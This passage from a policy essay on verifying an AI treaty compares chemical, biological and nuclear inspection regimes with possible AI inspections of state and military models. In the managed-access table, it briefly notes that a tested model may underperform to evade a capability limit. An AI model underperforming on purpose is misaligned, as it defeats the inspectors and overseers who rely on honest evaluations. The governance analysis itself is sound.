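The AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. The 2026 amendments did not change it.

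If the Canadian company in the earlier example sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could test it, but not the version the defence ministry adapted for attacking networks. Because of the word "exclusively", a system with both military and civilian uses stays within the Act, and a company cannot exempt a commercial product by also selling it to an army.

The exclusion partly reflects the EU's founding treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But governments are not entirely free to decide what counts as national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that EU law still applied when a government made telephone companies pass data to its security services. The AI Act's reference to any type of user seems designed to make a similar ruling harder.

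Another gap may matter more for superintelligence. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act does not cover models used for research and development before they go on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. But a company that never meant to sell a model and used it only to speed up its own AI research could argue that the Act did not apply. The most worrying models might therefore go untested in civilian as well as military hands.

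The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 with a similar exemption. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and their democratic institutions.

That condition makes the convention's exemption slightly narrower on paper than the AI Act's. However, the convention provides no inspectors to check whether governments meet it. If two parties disagree about what the condition requires, they have to settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means.

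### What rival states could borrow

The EU can class models by a crude measure because the consequences are mild. If it classes a harmless model as risky, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under a ban, the same mistake could stop a country's most valuable research project or lead to sanctions. Rival countries would demand much better evidence before accepting a classification from a foreign body.

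The member states also gave up less sovereignty than it seems. Most leading models come from American or Chinese companies, so European governments mainly gave the EU power over other countries' products, and they exempted their own armies and intelligence agencies. International inspection would require the United States and China to expose their own best models, including military ones.

The scientific panel may be the easiest part to copy. A treaty could let a majority of independent experts from many countries call for an inquiry, while a different body decides whether there was a breach. The great powers would still have their veto under the MIRI draft, but an expert alert would make using it more embarrassing. It would also give smaller states a way to raise a concern that both great powers preferred to ignore.

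The EU's main leverage, access to its market, would be much harder to copy in an international inspection system. A company may hand over its weights to keep its European customers, but a defence ministry has no customers to lose. The United States and China already restrict trade with each other in AI technology, so each has less access left to withhold from the other.

Even against companies, the EU has not yet shown that its power works when another government objects. Washington could try to keep American models from the AI Office, as it did with British testers, and use export law to enforce this. An American company would then have to break American law, pay a European fine, or leave the European market. The EU has no power to order Washington to let the testers in.

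## Chemical weapons inspections and their national-security exemptions

The EU's testers can inspect companies but not armies, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers both. Its 193 member states have given up chemical weapons, and any of them can ask international inspectors to search a military base in another. The treaty has rules for protecting secrets during an inspection, but it does not let a state refuse one on national-security grounds. At least two members have given themselves that power in their own laws.

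### Declarations and routine visits

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. They must also declare industrial plants that handle chemicals on any of three lists above set amounts. One list contains substances such as sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. Another includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites to check the declarations.

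Even these visits involve trade secrets, such as a chemical company's recipes. The treaty's annex on confidential information is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Some governments have gone further than the annex to protect secrets. Four years after the treaty took effect, Tucker complained in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that hosts could copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks, laptops and cameras before the inspectors left an industrial site. American officials drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals.

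The copying rule resembles what Daley wants for AI because it lets a state check what the monitors have collected. Tucker thought the rule invited interference by hostile officials. His concern was reasonable, since a host that reads an inspector's notes learns what the inspector suspects. In an AI inspection, the host would also learn the test questions.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

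A challenge inspection can cover any site in a member state's territory, including undeclared ones. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-member Executive Council. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires the request to include the information behind the state's suspicion.

The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and if at least 31 of its 41 members, three-quarters of the total, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members abstain or vote against stopping it. The MIRI draft borrowed the challenge inspection but reversed this default, so that no inspection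 goes ahead until the United States and China both agree.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the detailed timetable. The table shows the slowest permitted schedule for an undeclared site, with times counted from the inspection team's arrival at the airport or border crossing named in the request.

| Hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
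| −12 | The Director-General has told the state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team arrives |
| 12 | The state has started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state has accepted the boundary in the request or proposed another |
| 36 | The state has brought the team to the boundary, where the team can watch the exits and take samples |
| 108 | The state has let the team in |
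| 192 | The team has finished, unless the state agrees to an extension |

A state can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns where they want to go. It can use some of that time to dispute the boundary of the inspection area, and may propose a wider one that includes all of the area requested. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's boundary stands, but the state must still give the inspectors access to the area they asked for. While they wait, the inspectors can film traffic, check departing lorries and sample the air and soil outside, but they may not search people or private cars.

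Inspectors can tolerate a five-day delay at a chemical weapons plant because the equipment is hard to move and the chemicals can leave traces in soil and walls.

No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may send an observer, but the accused can refuse to admit one, and the final report will record the refusal. The inspectors report the facts they found and how much access they had. The council then decides whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Such decisions need two-thirds of the council, or 28 votes, so no single state has a veto.

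### How managed access protects secrets

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the team may see. The host may clear papers from desks, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment, which the treaty calls shrouding. It may ask inspectors to choose a share of the buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

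The host may also limit sample analysis to checking for the listed chemicals and the substances they break down into. Suppose a plant makes a new pesticide by a secret process. A full analysis might reveal the process, but the limited one would show only that the sample contained none of these substances.

A host that covers a tank must still make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the tank has nothing to do with the accusation, for example by lifting part of the cover. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to hide a breach. This duty is weak because people can disagree about what counts as a reasonable effort. A stubborn host could argue until the 84 hours allowed for the inspection ran out, and the inspectors could only describe the obstruction in their report.

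### Managed access in a data centre

Suppose a treaty on AI capability copied these rules, and Brazil accused the Canadian defence ministry from the earlier example of running a banned model. The ministry now has 60 racks of 32 AI chips each. It uses most of the racks for unrelated intelligence work and runs the model on one rack.

| Chemical rule | What happens at the ministry | What could go wrong |
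|---|---|---|
| Clear desks and log off computers | Staff put away the classified records of network intrusions | The same computers may hold the logs of which models have run |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Staff cover the racks that do other intelligence work, and inspectors measure their power use | Power use shows that chips are busy, but a banned model could be what keeps them busy |
| Choose rooms at random | Inspectors examine 12 of the 60 racks | They may miss the rack with the model |
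| Test only for listed chemicals | A test reports only whether the model is above the limit | The model may underperform |
| Admit one inspector | One person reads the training records | Everyone else has to trust that person |

Inspecting racks at random works well for finding large training runs but poorly for finding a finished model. If the ministry were using 30 racks to train a new model, a random sample of 12 would almost certainly include at least one of them. The same sample would have only a 20% chance of including the one rack that holds a finished model. To raise that chance to 75%, inspectors would have to examine 45 racks, which would leave the ministry with few secrets.

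The five days' notice is a bigger problem. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An employee could carry it out past inspectors, who have no right to search people. Staff could then delete the original, which, unlike sarin, would leave no residue. An AI treaty would need a way to prevent copying and preserve the logs from the moment notice is given, probably with monitoring equipment that inspectors had already installed.

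Managed access also protects only information unrelated to the treaty. The ministry could hide its other intelligence work and the sources of its intrusion records. But if the treaty limited a model's ability to attack networks, the ministry could not withhold information about that ability as unrelated. Testing in a secure enclave could limit inspectors to a yes-or-no result, but Brazil would still learn something about Canada's cyber forces.

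### Why no state has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet states have often suspected each other of violations. By 2001 the United States had publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons, but it never requested a challenge inspection there.

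Tucker suggests that Washington may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would demand to inspect an American site in return. He also thought inspectors were unlikely to find conclusive proof. If they found nothing, the accuser would have exposed its sources and helped its rival look innocent. Tucker warned that the longer states went without using the procedure, the more political a request would become and the more evidence others would expect. Six countries, including China, India and Russia, were already arguing that an accuser had to try every form of consultation first, although the treaty does not require this.

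In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. Perhaps the strikes were meant to punish an attack and prevent another, and an inspection would have done neither quickly. But the case is a bad sign for the MIRI draft, under which states are expected to try inspection before force.

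States have preferred milder procedures. The OPCW has set up missions to investigate the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in countries including Syria, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. In February 2026, five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with a frog toxin. Russia rejected this, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). On 5 March the five governments asked the OPCW's council to obtain a clarification from Russia. States must answer such requests within ten days, and Russia replied in eight. France wrote to the OPCW about the matter again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

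*莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Moscow has since asked OPCW experts to visit Russia and investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic substances. A state gives up very little sovereignty when it invites inspectors to collect evidence against its enemy.

Some members have also neglected the practical arrangements for inspections. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

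### What the United States reserved for itself

The treaty does not allow reservations to its main articles. The United States put its exemptions into its domestic law implementing the treaty, which Congress passed in October 1998, eighteen months after ratification. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

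The American exemption goes well beyond managed access. Under the treaty, a host can cover equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but it must let them into the site. A president who used the exemption to block a challenge inspection would probably be obeying American law and breaking the treaty. No president has had to make that choice, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection in the United States.

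Another section of the U.S. Code forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The OPCW uses a network of approved laboratories in many countries so that findings don't depend on one government's chemists. For samples taken in the United States, other members would have to rely on analysis done there. A similar rule for AI would keep a model's weights in the host country, and inspectors would have to run every test on machines there.

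If the owner of an American site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign state's suspicion could satisfy the OPCW and still be too weak to convince an American judge. The warrant requirement protects people from unreasonable searches, and the treaty allows constitutional limits on access, but it also requires the accusing state to share more of the intelligence it wanted to protect.

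Tucker reported in 2001 that India and Russia had begun taking steps to copy the American exemptions. India's version, section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility. It covers fewer sites than the American law but allows refusal for economic as well as security reasons.

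The United States also declared its relevant industrial plants three years late, in May 2000. In the meantime, European plants had to take most of the industry inspections, and in 1999 European governments refused to accept more until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could point to the American delay. Tucker wanted the president to promise not to use the security exemption, so that the United States could request an inspection in another country without inviting that country to refuse on the same grounds.

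An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Even if the treaty has no military exemption, like the MIRI draft, a legislature could add one when it turns the treaty into national law. To prevent this, the treaty could take effect for a state only after that state shows that its laws allow inspections.

### The inspection protocol that the biological treaty never got

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would expose biodefence work and the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies without catching cheats.

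Those objections fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, though they sound contradictory. Germs are easy to grow in ordinary equipment and easy to destroy before a visit, so inspectors would need very deep access to catch a violator. Much shallower access could reveal a vaccine maker's methods, or which diseases an army was unprepared for.

Biodefence makes it harder to judge what equipment is for, because researchers may build parts of a weapon to learn how to defend against it. In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. The government called both projects defensive. Inspectors could have confirmed that the equipment existed, but whether it was defensive depended on what its builders intended.

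For inspectors, AI resembles biology more than chemistry. A military stockpile of nerve agent weighs tonnes, but a germ culture can grow from a single vial, and a model's weights can be copied from a single drive. AI laboratories also have defensive reasons to create dangerous models, such as testing whether their monitoring would catch one. A capability limit would avoid arguments about intentions, because any model above it would be illegal whatever its purpose, but it would also ban some useful safety research.

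### Naming the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. By 2016 its declared weapons programme was thought to be gone, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. But the OPCW, the convention's inspection body, had checked the destruction of what Syria declared, and chemical attacks continued.

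At first, OPCW investigators could establish that an attack had occurred but not who was responsible. A joint team with the United Nations could name culprits until November 2017, when its mandate ended after Russia blocked an extension in the Security Council. Britain then called a special meeting of the treaty's members, where Russia had a vote but no veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Russia and Syria opposed it, and Russia argued that only the Security Council could take on that role.

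The new team published its first findings in April 2020. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the team found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The chlorine attack hit the hospital. In 2023 the team blamed the air force for a chlorine attack in Douma that killed 43 people. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and both Syria and Russia rejected its conclusions.

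In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. The decision got 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office in the organisation. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations.

The vote in The Hague is an encouraging precedent for an AI inspectorate because a majority of states gave the OPCW the authority to name a violator that a great power was protecting. But the vote did not make President Bashar al-Assad open his sites, and inspectors got wide access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. By April 2026 they had visited 20 locations and collected 19 samples, and the new government had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the OPCW (2026). At least two of the locations may be sites that Syria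 should have declared.

Syria's new government amended the old declaration in June 2026, confirming that it had been incomplete. The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although 19 of the 26 questions about its programme were still open ten days earlier. Abdulghany explains that the members had changed the test for restoring those rights from completing every required measure to making progress. The members rewarded a cooperating government, but their decision also shows that states can relax the consequences of a finding without disputing it.

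The investigators in Syria could draw on witnesses, remains of munitions and samples from victims even without the government's help. A state that secretly used a banned model for AI research might leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to examine.

### What 33 arms control treaties suggest for AI

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using Uppsala University's arms control database. The work was done at a two-day research event.

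Treaties between two states have the states inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The study's explanation is that mutual visits are manageable between two countries but not among hundreds, and that a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures show that states with many partners choose institutions more often, not that institutions inspect better. They also suggest that the MIRI draft is unusual, because it is meant to have many members but leaves the approval of training runs to inspectors from two.

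Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. It would visit sites to investigate anomalies, answer requests from states and make routine checks of the largest facilities. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, so under their proposal unusual computing activity could also trigger one automatically, without an accusation from any state.

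Automatic triggers would solve part of the problem that has kept the chemical procedure unused, because no government would have to reveal its spies or invite retaliation by requesting an inspection. But someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual. If 500 data centres reported weekly, and one report in a thousand looked suspicious for an innocent reason, the system would trigger 26 needless inspections a year. States would demand a higher threshold, which would miss more real breaches. A trigger based on computing activity could also miss a model that became more capable without using much more computing power. And a president with a national-security exemption could refuse an automatic inspection as easily as a requested one.

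Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three ways in which arms control for AI differs from older arms control, the most fundamental being dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This slightly overstates the contrast, because some chemicals are dual-use too. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as a weapon when someone intends to use it as one. But chemical inspectors can look for munitions or suspicious quantities, whereas a model's weights look much the same whatever people use them for.

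An AI inspectorate would also have difficulty matching industry pay. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years in the job, and it has lost so much experience as a result that in 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, but they would then return to firms with an interest in what they had seen.

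The study also warns that inspection rules for AI would become outdated quickly. The 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would have to keep revising their tests and methods, and a state that regretted letting them in could use each revision to reopen the argument about access.

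## Disputed findings by nuclear inspectors

Disputes over nuclear inspections in North Korea, Iraq and Iran each mixed three questions: what the inspectors had measured, whether it amounted to a breach, and what other states should do about it. An AI inspectorate would face the same questions, and better testing would mainly help answer the first.

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Its Director General reports suspected breaches to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors, which decides by a majority of those voting whether a state has broken its agreement. If the Board finds a breach, it must report the state to the UN Security Council.

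The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the agency does not inspect their arsenals. Other states can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, if they promise not to make explosives with it. Under North Korea's agreement, the agency would learn nothing classified about that military work. A similar clause for AI would let the Canadian defence ministry in the earlier example withdraw a declared model from inspection by promising to keep it below the limit.

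### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no inspection agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste. Inconsistencies began to appear in July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not match the fuel history North Korea gave. It also did not match the waste, as it should have if both came from the same batch.

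Inspectors can tell when plutonium was extracted because one form of it, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago it happened. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year and 9% in two years. The North Korean samples pointed to several extractions between 1989 and 1991.

Mistakes in declarations are common, and the IAEA (1993) noted that closer investigation normally clears them up. North Korea's explanations resolved only the minor ones. The samples were good evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing. The agency told North Korea that the amount could be grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes kilograms.

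The waste might have provided the answer, so the agency asked to visit two sites it believed were connected with waste storage. Its officials had briefly seen one of them in September 1992. It looked like a one-storey building under military control, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection. It offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

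On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond the routine sites. The Board called the access "essential and urgent". On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, accusing the United States of nuclear threats and the agency of bias. The agency replied that its inspection rights would last until the withdrawal took effect three months later, but North Korea still refused to admit the inspectors.

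On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach for refusing access, which could be established without any measurements. It did not find that North Korea had built a bomb or hidden plutonium. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. North Korea's agreement let it take most disputes to a tribunal of three arbitrators, but ruled out arbitration over this second finding.

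The response was much weaker. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it took effect, and kept the inspectors away from the two sites. A year later it began unloading fuel from the reactor. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the chance to set aside the rods needed to reconstruct the reactor's history would "be lost within days". North Korea froze the reactor that autumn under a deal with the United States, but according to a later IAEA report, the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

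### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The agency was firm with North Korea partly because it had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described that embarrassment at the time. After the war, the agency dismantled the programme, while a separate UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles.

UNSCOM relied on governments for experts and intelligence. Because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, the commission also began listening to Iraqi communications. In early 1999 American officials admitted to reporters that US spies had worked under cover of the inspections. Newspapers also reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the commission. By then the inspectors had left, and the American and British bombing of 1998 had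 hit the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

Some of this spying would have been hard to avoid, given the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, but the scandal gave Iraq a good argument against letting the inspectors return.

The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its own staff. Blix, who had moved from the IAEA to lead it, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return. This is a good rule for an AI inspectorate, though governments may offer less if they get nothing back. The MIRI draft would instead have the inspectorate pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.

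### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to disarm. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the inspectors thought the tubes were for rockets. They also found that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forged.

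Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The team found some old chemical munitions but no militarily significant stockpile.

The nuclear inspectors had been right, but their finding could not settle the argument because the two sides disagreed about who had to prove what. Iraq could not account for all the chemical and biological weapons it claimed to have destroyed. Blix's inspectors called these gaps unresolved, whereas the United States took them as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Security Council had threatened "serious consequences" without specifying who would decide when to impose them. France and Russia wanted the inspections to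 continue, while the United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions already allowed them to use force.

During the same inspections, a dispute about missiles ended much better. The UN had limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq's own records showed that one type, the Al Samoud 2, had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq argued that the missiles would stay within the limit once fitted with guidance systems and other equipment. Experts from several countries met for two days in February 2003 and agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it had destroyed about 70 by the time the war began.

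The dispute over Iraq's missile is the closest precedent for enforcing an AI capability limit. The limit was numerical, Iraq disputed the test conditions, and outside experts judged what the missile could do. Enforcement was easier because Iraq had supplied the data and the order covered a specific weapon. Iraq was also under threat of invasion, so a great power probably would not have obeyed as quickly. The United States still invaded after Iraq complied with the order.

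### Iran's 24-day procedure

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work, tried to prevent long arguments over access. If the IAEA suspected secret activity at an undeclared site, it first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, and Iran had no deadline to answer. The timetable started only when the agency requested access. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal, sets out this timetable.

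| Day | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency has requested access in writing and given its reasons |
| 14 | Iran and the agency have agreed on access or another way to resolve the concern |
| 21 | If they have not, the members of the Joint Commission have advised on a solution |
| 24 | Iran has carried it out |

*Annex IV* of the Iran nuclear deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists eight members of the Joint Commission: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. Each had one vote, and five votes were enough to decide on access, so the four Western states and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. No member could block a decision by staying away, because the commission needed no quorum.

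That majority depended on the United States, which left the deal in 2018. The deal still required five votes, but only four Western votes remained, so any decision against Iran would have needed support from Russia, China or Iran itself. The members apparently never had to vote on access.

Military sites were not exempt, but the agency could not use its requests to interfere with military activities. Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to hide evidence. This objection is weaker for uranium, because tiny particles can survive a clean-up for years. It applies more strongly to computer simulations of nuclear explosions, which the deal also banned, because someone could delete the files in minutes. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with deleted model weights.

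The deal also limited the use of the veto. SIPRI notes that earlier UN sanctions would return if Iran significantly failed to keep its commitments. Any of the other states in the deal could start the process by complaining to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A Russian veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in September 2025. Russia and China could not block the sanctions with a veto, but they refused to recognise the result, and the procedure did not make them enforce the sanctions.

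### The finding against Iran

Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at several sites that Iran had never declared. Western officials suspected the particles came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran said it had declared everything it had to and that its nuclear programme was peaceful. In the preamble to its resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board accused Iran of giving explanations that were not technically credible and of "sanitizing locations" (IAEA, 2025).

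The resolution found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate with the investigation, according to *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations* (Kyabram Free Press). As with North Korea, this finding did not require proof of a weapons programme. The vote was 19 for and 3 against, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

Iran replied that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports. That day it also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States later joined the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

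The timing made it easier for Iran to portray the agency as part of a military campaign, although the Board had not authorised an attack and Israel is unlikely to have planned one overnight. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but they could not enter the bombed ones.

The Board has since passed three more resolutions. The table also draws on Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

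| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 | Announced a new enrichment plant |
| 20 November 2025 | Tells Iran to comply fully and account for its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | Orders Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | Ruled out access to bombed sites before a final deal with Washington |
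| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Argued that the war made inspections impossible |

The agency's statute requires the Board to report a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline, and in this case the Board took almost 15 months. New UN penalties remain unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iranian officials argue that the United States and Israel attacked sites under inspection and then used the disruption to condemn Iran. On 13 November, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but promised to resume inspections fully when conditions allowed. At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out visits to attacked or threatened sites until the agency condemned the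 strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

Iran has a reasonable case for delaying visits to places that might be bombed again, though the Western powers say that nothing technical now prevents inspections. Its case for withholding information is weaker, because it could report what happened to its uranium without admitting inspectors. Before the strikes it had 972 pounds (441 kg) of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further.

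Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. It does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

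### Who may ask, and what silence means

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) puts each inspection request to a vote, rather than setting an annual quota of the kind Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about. Any member can request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours of the request. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, so if both sit on the council, 20 abstentions among the other 49 members are enough to block an inspection.

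Once inspectors are in the country, they must submit a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. Abstaining, which counts against starting an inspection, therefore helps keep one going. This makes sense, because the accused state has the strongest reason to lobby for an end to the inspection just as the inspectors begin to find something.

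| Procedure | Who may ask | Votes needed | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | A majority of Board members voting can declare access essential and urgent | The state is under less pressure to admit inspectors |
| 2015 Iran deal | The agency | Five of eight to advise on a solution | Iran receives no instruction |
| Test ban, starting an inspection | Any member | 30 of 51 to approve | No inspection |
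| Test ban, continuing one | No new request needed | 26 of 51 to stop | The inspection continues |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | 31 of 41 to stop | The inspection goes ahead |
| MIRI draft | Any party | The United States and China must both agree | No inspection |

The voting rule can determine whether the same evidence leads to an official breach. If the IAEA's Board had needed the share of all its members that the test-ban council needs to approve an inspection, the threshold would have been 21 votes. The June 2025 finding against Iran would have failed, but both of the 2026 resolutions would have passed. If the Board had needed two-thirds of all its members, as the chemical weapons council does for a finding, the threshold would have been 24 votes and all four resolutions would have failed.

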